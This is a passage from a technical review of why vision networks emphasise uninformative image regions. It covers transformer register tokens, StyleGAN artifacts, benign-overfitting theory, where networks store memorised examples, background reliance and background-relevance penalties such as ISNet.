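| Ridge (ignores the corner) | 0 | +30 | +30 |
| Ridge + half the corner (adds noise) | +15 | +30 | +45 |

Only the first network reacts in opposite ways to the two partial changes and does not react to the complete one. A real network would probably cancel only part of the noise, so the last column would be small rather than zero. The water table is only one possible source of shared noise, and a negative result would not rule out the others.

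### Background patches as working space

Vision transformers can emphasise an empty region for a different reason. They represent each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. At every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token take in information from all the others. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and summarises the image.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed odd bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, a large transformer trained on unlabelled images. The spots came from about 2 percent of the tokens, whose norm (the overall size of their numbers) was roughly ten times that of the rest. These tokens were mostly in areas of background where a patch looks much like its neighbours. In a 40-layer version, they began to stand out around layer 15. They appeared only after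 a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to find out what these outlier tokens contained. The models were less accurate at predicting a token's position from an outlier than from an ordinary token (22.8 percent against 41.7 percent), and worse at reconstructing the pixels of its patch. But they were better at classifying the whole image from an outlier, with 79.1 percent accuracy against 17.1 percent on a data set of aircraft types, and 69.0 percent against 65.8 percent on ImageNet.

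"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes that the network learns to overwrite tokens from redundant patches with information about the whole image. To test this, the researchers gave the network a few spare tokens, called registers, that belonged to no patch. The outliers disappeared from the image, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3 to 84.8 percent.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that the stored content matters but its location does not. In OpenCLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions, the outliers appeared at layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons seemed to produce them. The researchers could move the outliers to any patch by editing those neurons' activations. Moving them to an extra token outside the image left ImageNet accuracy at 71.3 percent. Setting the neurons to zero instead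 reduced accuracy by about 20 percent.

### Later findings and a rival explanation

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the analysis on more networks. They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model, where outliers were about 2.5 times as likely as other tokens to come from low-information areas. They also found outliers in some small models, so size alone does not explain them. The table shows how accurately the class of an ImageNet picture could be predicted from a single token. In the table, "outliers" are the 2 percent of tokens with the largest norms, even in a model like DINOv2-S that has no distinct group of high-norm tokens.

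| Network | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (largest) | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DINOv2-S (small) | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

Swin restricts attention to windows, and PVT shrinks its grid of tokens with depth, much as a convolutional network does. In these two designs, the outliers held little more information about the class than ordinary tokens did, or held less. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that the cause of the outliers is still unknown.

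Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, think the large norms are a side effect of a more basic behavior, a shortcut they call "lazy aggregation". They propose that, because training labels describe the whole image and most patches are background, the transformer uses attention to spread information about the object into the background patches.

They measured how closely each patch's token matched the class token, and counted how often the best match lay inside the box around the object. The figure was 42.7 percent for an ordinary transformer and 41.5 percent after adding registers. Registers removed the large norms, so this result supports their view that the norms are not the root of the problem. In a smaller transformer, replacing global attention with small windows in every layer raised the figure from 50.1 to 59.8 percent but cut accuracy from 72.3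 to 63.9 percent, so the spreading that global attention allows seems to be useful to the network.

In another test, they masked the half of the input picture's patches that best matched the class token, which is the network's summary of the picture. Accuracy did not fall and could rise slightly, whereas masking the worst-matching patches reduced accuracy sharply. The pixels of the highlighted background were therefore unnecessary, even though the tokens at those positions resembled the class token.

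Together with the results of Jiang and colleagues, this suggests a test for whether a network uses an empty region as working space. Changing the region's pixels should have little effect, while erasing its activations at a hidden layer should seriously harm the network's performance. Moving those activations to a spare location should then restore most of the lost performance. The last step matters because erasing the activations would also harm performance if they just described nearby parts of the image.

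Some designers now use such storage deliberately. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) adds registers to each image in a sequence and uses them to exchange information between images.

### Is there anything similar in convolutional networks?

The direct evidence so far suggests that convolutional networks don't develop large-norm outliers. Shi and colleagues found none in ResNets, which are convolutional, under any of three kinds of training. The ResNets' best-matching location also fell on the object more often than the transformers' did. For networks trained on class labels, the rates were 68.4 percent for ResNets and 42.7 percent for transformers.

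The nearest parallel comes from StyleGAN, a convolutional network that generates pictures instead of classifying them. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced droplet-like blobs in StyleGAN's pictures to an intense spot in its activation maps. The spot appeared once the maps reached 64 by 64 cells and grew stronger in later layers. They blamed instance normalisation, which rescales each map by its own mean and standard deviation and so erases the map's overall strength.

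A spike can get around this. Suppose half the cells in a 64-by-64 map hold 1 and the other half hold −1, giving a standard deviation of 1. Changing a single cell to 111 roughly doubles the standard deviation, and normalisation then halves every other value. The network can therefore control the strength of the signal everywhere else by adjusting the spike. Karras and colleagues found that the roughly 0.1 percent of pictures without a droplet were badly corrupted, and that the droplets vanished when they removed the normalisation.

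*Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) argues instead that high values arise at random in early or intermediate layers and that instance normalisation amplifies them. The corrupted pictures are consistent with both accounts, because later layers could have come to depend on the spike during training even if it began as an accident. In either case, the spike affects the scale of the signal and, unlike a transformer's outliers, does not store a description of the picture.

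Working space is an unlikely explanation for the seismic corners, at least where they first appear. Attention can carry information across an entire image in one layer, but a convolution can only collect it from nearby cells. A third-layer cell in the 3-by-3 seismic network receives information from less than 1 percent of the dispersion image, so it cannot hold a summary of the whole. Fifth-layer cells draw on more of the image, but storage there would be of little use because the dense layer that follows receives every cell directly.

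## Evidence that over-complex networks learn from noise

Crocker and colleagues believed that five layers made their networks too complex, and that the bright corners were a sign of overfitting. Large networks can fit noise, but there are two kinds. Label noise is an error in the target, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". Input noise is useless detail in the image, such as speckle in a corner. Most of the experiments concern label noise, but Crocker and colleagues suspected that their networks were fitting input noise in the corners of the seismic images.

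### Networks that fit random labels and random pixels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a random label and trained standard networks on the result. The labels had no relation to the pictures, so the networks could learn nothing from them that would help beat the 10 percent that guessing would score on the test pictures. They still fitted the training set almost perfectly.

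| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

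Zhang and colleagues also replaced the pictures with random pixels. The networks still fitted the training set, and their training error began to fall sooner than it had with real pictures and random labels. This is probably because two noise images differ more than two photographs of the same kind of object, which makes them easier for a network to tell apart. A network can therefore use random detail to identify a training image and recall its label.

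When only some of the labels were random, the networks again fitted every training example, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned the remaining patterns and memorised the random labels. Common precautions against overfitting, such as penalising large weights, improved test accuracy but were neither necessary nor sufficient for good results.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from these experiments that the range of functions such networks can learn is not simple, although the networks generalise well. A network's ability to memorise is therefore a poor clue to whether a suspicious saliency map reflects overfitting to noise, because nearly every modern network can memorise, including those that do well on new data.

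### Regular patterns come first

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found that networks learn shared patterns before they memorise. When part of the training set had random labels, accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels.

They also trained 100 copies of a network for one pass through the data. On real pictures, the copies consistently got the same examples right and the same ones wrong. With random pixels instead of pictures, how often the copies got each example right varied about as much as it would by chance. Networks that memorised real data one example at a time should not have shown the agreement seen on real pictures.

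Given this order, an investigator could test the seismic corners by saving the network at intervals during training and measuring the corners' enrichment each time. If enrichment rises while held-out error is still falling, the network has probably learned a pattern that recurs across the data. If enrichment starts to rise only after held-out error has levelled off, memorisation is more plausible.

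The seismic targets contain no wrong labels, since each simulation starts from a known slice of ground. But different slices can produce nearly the same dispersion image, so even the best possible prediction from the image would leave some error. During training, the network can reduce that error only by memorising individual examples, much as it would with wrong labels, and it could use any distinctive detail in the image to recognise them.

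### A model with one informative patch and one empty patch

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyses input noise in a setting where the uninformative region is explicitly defined. Each input has two patches in random order, and each patch is a list of d numbers. The signal patch is a fixed pattern μ if the label is 1, and −μ if the label is −1. The noise patch holds random values with standard deviation σ, unrelated to the label or the signal.

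The network applies each filter to both patches, sets negative responses to zero and raises the rest to a power q greater than 2. It then adds up the results with fixed positive or negative signs. Training changes only the filters.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the length of the signal patch with the typical length of a noise patch, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared values:

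SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

Whether the filters mainly learn the signal or the noise depends on n · SNR^q, where n is the number of training examples. If this product is well above 1, the filters learn the signal and barely respond to the noise, and the network does well on new data. If it is well below 1, the filters memorise the noise patches and learn too little of the signal, so the test loss stays high. Training loss approaches zero in both cases. The exact boundary also involves constants and logarithms, which the examples below ignore.

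Suppose the signal has length 10, σ is 1 and each patch holds 10,000 numbers. The SNR is then 10/100 = 0.1, and with q = 3 its cube is 0.001.

| Training examples | n · SNR³ | What the filters learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | The noise |
| 1,000 | 1 | Near the boundary |
| 100,000 | 100 | The signal |

Doubling the length of the signal would move the boundary from 1,000 examples to 125. These figures illustrate the formula but are far outside the conditions of the proof. For q = 3, Cao and colleagues require d to grow at least as fast as n⁴, which would mean patches of around a trillion numbers for 1,000 examples.

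### Why fitted noise can be harmless

Gradient descent changes a filter by adding multiples of the training patches to it. After training, each filter is therefore a sum:

w = w₀ ± γ · μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ · ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

Here w₀ is the filter's random starting point and ξᵢ is the noise patch of training example i. The number γ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ρᵢ measures how much of example i's noise it has memorised.

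In high dimensions, independent noise patches are nearly at right angles to one another. For patches of d numbers, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√d of full alignment. With 10,000 numbers per patch, that is 1 percent, so a filter that responds to one training example's noise with a strength of 1 would typically respond to a new example's noise with a strength of 0.01.

These small responses add up if the filter memorises many examples. Their signs are random, so n equally memorised patches produce a response of about √(n/d) to new noise. The memorised noise is harmless as long as the response to the signal is much larger.

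Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out when that happens for ordinary ReLU filters. They also flipped a fraction p of the labels. The signal patch points to the wrong answer in a flipped example, so the network has to memorise noise to fit it. They proved that the learned signal grows in a fixed proportion, about SNR², to the total memorised noise. If every ρᵢ is about 1, the response to the signal is therefore about n · SNR². Dividing this by the stray response and squaring gives

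(n · SNR²)² / (n/d) = n‖μ‖⁴ / (σ⁴d)

which is the quantity in their theorem. Above one threshold, the error on new data is close to p, the lowest possible when a fraction p of the test labels is also wrong. Below another, it is at least 10 percentage points higher. Researchers call the good case benign overfitting, because the network fits the noise in its training set without harm, and the bad case harmful overfitting.

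In one simulation, n is 20, d is 100, σ is 1, the signal has length 5 and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. The SNR is 0.5, so the response to the signal is about 20 × 0.25 = 5. The stray response is about 0.45, and the squared ratio of the two is 125. Training loss fell almost to zero, and test error reached the ideal 10 percent. A signal of length 1 would produce a response of 0.2, which is smaller than the stray response.

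The theory also supports comparing a region's enrichment on training and held-out images, because a filter that has memorised one image's noise patch responds only weakly to the noise patch of a new image.

### Later versions of the theory

*Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) studies a signal that is harder to learn. The label depends on a combination of two features, and no linear rule can predict it better than guessing. The boundary between benign and harmful overfitting again involved the same quantity, as long as the patterns for the two classes were not too similar.

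*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied the two-patch data with correct labels and a weak signal. Ordinary training fitted the training set but left a test error of at least 24 percent. Flipping a small, freshly chosen share of the labels at every training step stopped the memorised noise from growing while the learned signal continued to grow, and test error became very small. Label noise that keeps changing therefore makes it difficult for a network to memorise input noise, although fixed wrong labels force it to do so.

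Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16 on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the images. Changing the labels during training improved test accuracy, and improved it more when the added noise was stronger. This is some evidence that the effect extends to deep networks, which the proof does not cover.

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to a network's outputs during training. It separates a signal channel, which affects predictions on new data, from a reservoir, which doesn't. Noise therefore raises test error only if it ends up in the signal channel.

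Overfitting is not always benign, though. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that in most practical settings, image generators that learn by removing noise cannot have both a small training loss and a small test loss.

### How well the theory fits the seismic corners

The two-patch networks have only one trained layer, so the theory about them cannot explain why a network would start to emphasize uninformative parts of its input at the third layer. Cao and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both leave deep networks to future work.

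The seismic data also doesn't meet the theory's size requirement. The proofs need each patch to contain many more numbers than there are training examples, and Kou and colleagues require d, the count of numbers in a patch, to exceed roughly n², where n is the number of training examples. A corner of 80 by 38 pixels has 3,040 numbers, while the training set has 80,000 images. At most 3,040 patches of that size can all be at right angles to one another, so the corners must overlap heavily. A simple filter that had memorised many of them would also respond to the corners of new images, which should raise the held-out error. Crocker and colleagues saw no sign of this. A deep network might separate the corners better than a simple filter can, but the theory doesn't cover that case.

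The corners are also faint, which lowers the norm of the noise patch and raises the SNR. This suggests that the seismic networks fall on the side of the boundary where filters learn the signal. The comparison is loose, though, because the useful part of a dispersion image is the ridge's exact shape rather than a fixed bright pattern, and small differences in shape could be weaker than the variation in the corners.

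The kind of output also differs. A small stray response to noise changes a classifier's answer only if it flips the sign of the output, whereas any stray response shifts a network's velocity prediction a little.

### Do networks memorise in their late layers?

Crocker and colleagues saw the corners appear late in the network and removed the late layers. Studies of label noise independently support the idea that late layers memorise. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trace this idea to two papers from 2021. In the first, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur predicted a picture's label at each layer from the labels of the training pictures with the most similar activations. A cat mislabelled "dog" typically had cats as its neighbours until the last few layers, where its neighbours were dogs. The second, *On the geometry of generalization and memorization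 in deep neural networks*, reached a similar conclusion from the geometry of each layer's activations. A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), also infers from neighbour tests that only the very last layers memorise.

Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, tested how useful each part of an 18-layer network remained after training on wrong labels. They trained simple classifiers on the activations at four depths to recognise classes that the network had never seen. In most cases, only the activations from the last block had become less useful. The exception was a training set with 80 percent wrong labels, spread evenly over the classes, which made the activations from every block less useful.

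Maini and colleagues challenged the idea with several experiments on network weights. They trained two residual networks and a vision transformer on small images, 10 percent of which had wrong labels.

- **Gradients.** They measured how strongly correct and wrong labels pulled on each layer's weights during training. The wrong labels exerted about as much total pull as all the correct ones, and no layer stood out.
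- **Rewinding.** They restored one layer of a finished network to its weights from earlier in training. Rewinding the last layers hardly affected the network's recall of wrong labels, even when the restored weights came from before it had memorised most of them.
- **Retraining.** They reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled pictures only. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels. The other layers must already have held the necessary information.
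- **Removing neurons.** They switched off the most important neurons one by one until the prediction for a picture changed. In convolutional layers, a "neuron" here means a whole filter.

Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Fewer than 10 neurons were enough for over 90 percent of the memorised examples. The neurons were spread over many layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of picture.

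The small number of neurons is limited evidence about storage, because removing a few neurons could overturn a memorised prediction that wins by a narrow margin, even if many other neurons contribute to it. The retraining experiment is more convincing because it shows that most layers are individually unnecessary. However, it is informative only when the wrong labels return. If they don't, the reset layer may just have found a different solution.

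Maini and colleagues then tried to control where the memorising happens. They kept some neurons active for every picture and assigned each of the others to particular pictures, activating it only when those pictures came up in training. Switching off the assigned neurons after training cut the recall of wrong labels on CIFAR-10 from 99.3 to 3.1 percent and raised test accuracy from 79.3 to 82.7 percent, so memorising had done some harm. But accuracy on the correctly labelled training pictures fell from 99.9 to 90.8 percent, mostly because the network now misclassified unusual or ambiguous examples.

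Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, support the view that memorising affects more than the last layers. They compared each layer's activations at many points in training. While an 18-layer residual network was memorising unusual pictures, its activations changed clearly in the first convolutional layer and at the end of the fourth block, but not in every layer. In a vision transformer, the layers changed together.

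These findings are compatible. A small difference that starts in an early layer may not separate a mislabelled cat from the other cats until later layers amplify it. Tests of activations would then point to the late layers, even though recalling the label also depends on the early ones. Similarly, the effect that first appears at the third layer in the seismic maps may have started in an earlier layer.

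### Saliency maps of mislabelled pictures

Ortego and colleagues provide the most direct link between memorisation and saliency maps. For each picture that a network had learned to mislabel, they compared the class activation map for the true class with the map for the wrong one.

The maps for the wrong class shifted away from areas that mattered for the true class. In a picture of a bridge labeled "dock", the map left out the right-hand part of the bridge. In a picture of candles labeled "lobster", it covered the whole lamp instead of concentrating on the candles. Ortego and colleagues suggest that the network attended to areas that could help explain the wrong label.

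This shows that memorisation can coincide with emphasis on the wrong parts of an image, but the evidence is five pictures without controls. The maps describe the last convolutional layer, so they cannot show where the shift began. The emphasis also moved to different parts of visible objects depending on the picture. In the seismic maps, by contrast, Crocker and colleagues report similar results for different images. A pattern that recurs across the data set explains this more easily than a separate identifying feature in each image.

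### Depth, width and parameter count

A network can be "too complex" by having too many layers, too many filters or neurons per layer, or too many parameters in total. Crocker and colleagues used fewer layers, but their recommended network has more parameters than the ones it replaced.

A network's parameter count limits what it can memorise. Zhang and colleagues show that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters, far fewer than any network in their experiments had.

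Memorising arbitrary velocity images is much harder, because the 80,000 seismic targets contain about 92 million pixels in total. The recommended network has more parameters than that and the five-layer networks have far fewer, so parameter count is a poor reason to suspect the five-layer networks of overfitting more than the recommended one.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to how well a network generalises. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a fully connected network with three hidden layers had slightly more parameters than the Inception network. Both fitted their training sets completely, but with true labels the fully connected network reached 52.4 percent test accuracy and the Inception network reached 85.8 percent.

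The evidence on width mostly contradicts the idea that extra capacity makes noise more harmful. Arpit and colleagues found that noisy versions of MNIST needed wider networks than clean MNIST to reach their best held-out accuracy. They found the same for CIFAR-10 when random pixels replaced some of the pictures, but with random labels they saw no relationship between the noise and the width needed. They suggest that a wider network can fit the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned from the others.

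*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) reports a similar result for simple networks whose first layer stays random. Models with more parameters than training examples had the lowest test error, if the noise in the data was not too strong. In the two-patch theory, the quantity that separates benign from harmful overfitting does not include the number of filters, although the proofs place some conditions on that number.

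Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, tested small fully connected networks that distinguish a 4 from a 9. After Kumar blanked a random 7-by-7 patch of each picture, a network with 64 hidden neurons had an F1 score of 0.862, and one with 24 had a score of 0.847. The wider network did better here too, but the difference is small and comes from a single easy data set.

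Crocker and colleagues changed the network's depth, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of depth. Zhang and colleagues show that the parameters needed for memorising can be spread over many narrow layers or placed in a few wide ones, so a shallow network is not inherently less able to memorise. Depth could still affect which details are easiest for a network to use.

An experiment could separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count by keeping the dense layer the same size. Pooling the last 32 maps of the two-layer seismic network down to 20 by 11 cells would give its dense layer 7,040 inputs, as in the five-layer networks. Extra pooling widens the area of the input that each cell covers, so the comparison would also need a five-layer network with less pooling. If the corners affected the predictions of the deep networks but not the shallow ones, whatever the size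 of the dense layer, depth would be the likely cause. Training the same designs on mismatched pairs of images and targets would show whether the deeper ones also memorise more easily.

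## What it means for new data, and what reduces the reliance

A network that relies on an empty corner of the image can still do well on new data if the corner looks the same as in the training data and keeps the same relation to the rest of the image. If either changes, the error can grow quickly, as two small linear models show.

### How a small reliance becomes a large error

Suppose a corner contains 100 pixels of pure noise, each independent of the others and with a standard deviation of 1. Training has left the model with a weight of 0.01 on every one of these pixels. The corner then adds a random amount to each prediction, with variance

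Σ wⱼ²σ² = 100 × 0.01² × 1² = 0.01

If the target has a variance of 1, this is too small to notice in the held-out error. At a noisier site, where the standard deviation is 5, the added variance is 100 × 0.01² × 5² = 0.25. The typical error from this source grows from 0.1 to 0.5, even though the model hasn't changed.

The noise could do harm even at its original standard deviation if a fault made all 100 pixels rise and fall together, because their contributions would no longer average out. The corner would add 100 × 0.01 = 1 times the shared noise, so the added variance would be 1.

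The second model cancels noise, as in the earlier suppressor example, by subtracting the corner's reading, d, from s + d to get the target s. At a new site, the corner holds different noise, e, with the same variance v as d and a correlation of ρ with it. The error is d − e, and its variance is

Var(d − e) = v + v − 2ρv = 2v(1 − ρ)

Under training conditions, ρ is 1 and the error is zero. If the corner stops tracking the noise in the signal, ρ is 0 and the error variance is 2v, twice that of a model that subtracts nothing. The subtraction helps only when ρ is above 0.5. If the corner went blank, the model would subtract zero and its error variance would be v, so a dead sensor would do less harm than one that picks up unrelated noise.

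### What happens when the background changes

Most of the evidence comes from photographs, where the background does carry information about the class. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random one. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks.

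| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only (guessing scores 11%) | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The fair measure of reliance is the difference between the second and third rows, because both involve cutting and pasting. It is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Ordinary test accuracy did not show this gap, because the two networks are almost equally accurate on the original photographs.

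Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5 percent of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, asked whether backgrounds that mislead some networks also mislead others. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing of eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, then tested another 20 classifiers on that pairing with new photographs. Li excluded any classifier whose accuracy changed by more than 1 percentage point when objects were pasted back onto their own backgrounds. The remaining 14 had an average accuracy of 50.3 percent on random pairings and 43.7 percent on the hardest one.

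Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, accounted for most of the drop. In the first group of classifiers, a building behind an aeroplane lowered accuracy by 51 points compared with a plain grey background, while clouds lowered it by 4. An average over many backgrounds can therefore mask a large drop in accuracy on a few of them.

How a model makes its decision also affects how much it relies on the background. A diffusion classifier is an image generator used as a classifier. It chooses the class description that lets it reconstruct the image with the least error. Because that error is summed over all pixels, a large background can outweigh the object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found such a classifier more sensitive than the baseline to every background change tested. With the background removed, the diffusion classifier reached 81.30 percent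 accuracy and the baseline 97.14 percent.

### Forecasting the damage from measured reliance

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, predict a model's error on new data from its measured reliance. They study vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and cues such as a sticker bearing the wrong word. Their forecast is

error on new data = error on source data + reliance × shift

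Reliance is the extra error when an edit makes the cue point to the wrong answer, compared with a control edit. Shift is the share of new questions on which the cue misleads. Suppose model A has an error of 5 percent and a reliance of 30 points, while model B has an error of 12 percent and a reliance of 5 points. If the shift is 80 percent, the forecast error is 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 29 percent for A and 12 + 0.8 × 5 = 16 percent for B. Model A is the better choice only if the shift is below 28 percent.

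Mohammad and Younis measured reliance on 100 edited images per cue. Across nine models that they did not use to design the score, ranking by reliance closely matched ranking by errors on photographs with real stickers (a rank correlation of 0.93). They also ran preregistered tests on images where the scene usually suggested the wrong answer. Choosing a model by the forecast instead of by its source error reduced the chosen model's error from 30.4 to 18.8 percent on two image collections, but did not help on a third.

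A model's reliance on the scene was a poor predictor of its reliance on text in the image. For the seismic networks, this suggests measuring the effect of the specific corner, since a general robustness test might miss it. The shift would be harder to define there because a corner can change gradually and the output is a number, so the effect may not be linear.

### Can a saliency map give advance warning?

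Measuring reliance requires knowing which cue to edit. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an investigator could notice an unsuspected cue by looking at saliency maps. The test used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, with three planted cues, each tied to one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

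When a cue was added to an image of another class, networks that relied on the cue assigned the image to the cue's class more than 85 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for networks that did not rely on it. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical.

| Images | Gradient map, network relies on the tag | Gradient map, network ignores it | Guided backpropagation, network relies on the tag | Guided backpropagation, network ignores it |
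|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient maps were slightly closer to the ideal map for a network that relies on the tag when the network actually ignored it. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network relied on it. With the blurred background, all the saliency methods performed poorly, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

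Images without the tag were no more helpful. The gradient maps of the two kinds of network differed, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, but separately trained networks often produce different maps anyway. An investigator also usually has no second network for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. When the classifier relied on a planted cue and nobody had mentioned cues, the median rating was 3 with saliency maps and 4 with no explanation. With saliency maps, the median stayed at 3 when people were told about possible cues. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, knew about the cues and also saw scores from TCAV, a method that tests a network's dependence on a concept the user names.

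*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues, and it proposes a common scale for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. However, a person looking at a single network's maps might not notice a difference that a statistical comparison can detect.

Sometimes the cue is not in the test image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a picture that a network misclassified because of a patch in its training images. Grad-CAM could not highlight the patch because the picture didn't contain one, but tracing the error back to the training images revealed it. In Birchfield's experiment, however, Grad-CAM highlighted the corner where the marker would have been, so it can sometimes reveal reliance on a missing cue.

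The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) concludes that shortcuts, especially complex ones, remain difficult to find with standard explanation tools, and that deciding which features are spurious takes domain knowledge. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps of where known attributes contribute to predictions, then intervenes on those regions inside a trained network to see whether its performance changes. This is a stronger test than inspecting the maps alone, but it starts from attributes that someone has already identified.

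Neither these studies nor Crocker and colleagues tested whether the onset layer predicts error on out-of-distribution data. To find out, researchers could train a few dozen seismic networks with different starting weights and depths, then record each one's onset layer, response to corner swaps and error on simulations with new equipment. The onset layer would be useful for prediction only if it improved on a forecast based on the swaps alone. Tsoy's finding that the damage from shortcuts was spread across layers gives some reason to doubt that it would.

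### Penalising relevance in the background

If a network does rely on a region it should ignore, one remedy is to penalise emphasis on that region during training. ISNet, the subject of *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, does this with maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. Its training loss is

loss = (1 − P) · classification loss + P · background relevance

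where P, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. A mask for each training image tells the program which pixels are background. People can draw the masks or use a segmentation network. The finished network needs neither masks nor maps, so it runs as fast as an ordinary one.

ISNet makes a separate map for every class, which is slow when there are many classes. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) introduced versions that need only one or two maps per image. They estimated that training on 120 dog breeds would take about two months with the original and about a day with the faster versions.

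An ordinary network scored 100 percent on digits with white background pixels whose positions gave away the class. Its accuracy fell to 65.4 percent when these pixels were removed, and to 12.4 percent when they indicated the wrong digit. All the ISNet versions scored between 96.7 and 98.5 percent on every test set.

In a harder test, a number in the background of each dog photograph indicated the breed. Bassi and colleagues also trained networks to recognise COVID-19 and pneumonia on chest X-rays. Different classes in the training data came from different hospitals, and they tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. The dog columns show AUROC (0.5 is chance level), and the last column shows F1.

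| Network | Dogs, number present | Dogs, number removed | Dogs, misleading number | X-rays from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.454 | 0.546 |
| RRR (penalises gradients) | 0.941 | 0.569 | 0.465 | 0.550 |
| GAIN (penalises Grad-CAM) | 0.804 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.466 |
| Erase the background, then classify | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Dual ISNet | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.715 |
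| Selective ISNet | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.770 |

The original ISNet scored 0.773 on the X-rays. Erasing the background before classification helped less. Bassi and colleagues explain that the classifiers still used the erased area and the lung borders as shortcuts, which is another case of a mask's shape revealing information.

They also tried penalising background relevance at several layers instead of only at the input. The program shrinks each mask to the size of the layer's map and gives most weight to the layers with the largest penalties. This raised the Selective ISNet's score on the dogs from about 0.80 to 0.90 but did not improve the Dual ISNet, which had already scored 0.905. Layer-wise maps can therefore be useful in training, but this experiment doesn't identify which layer is responsible for the reliance.

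### How a penalty can clean the map but not the network

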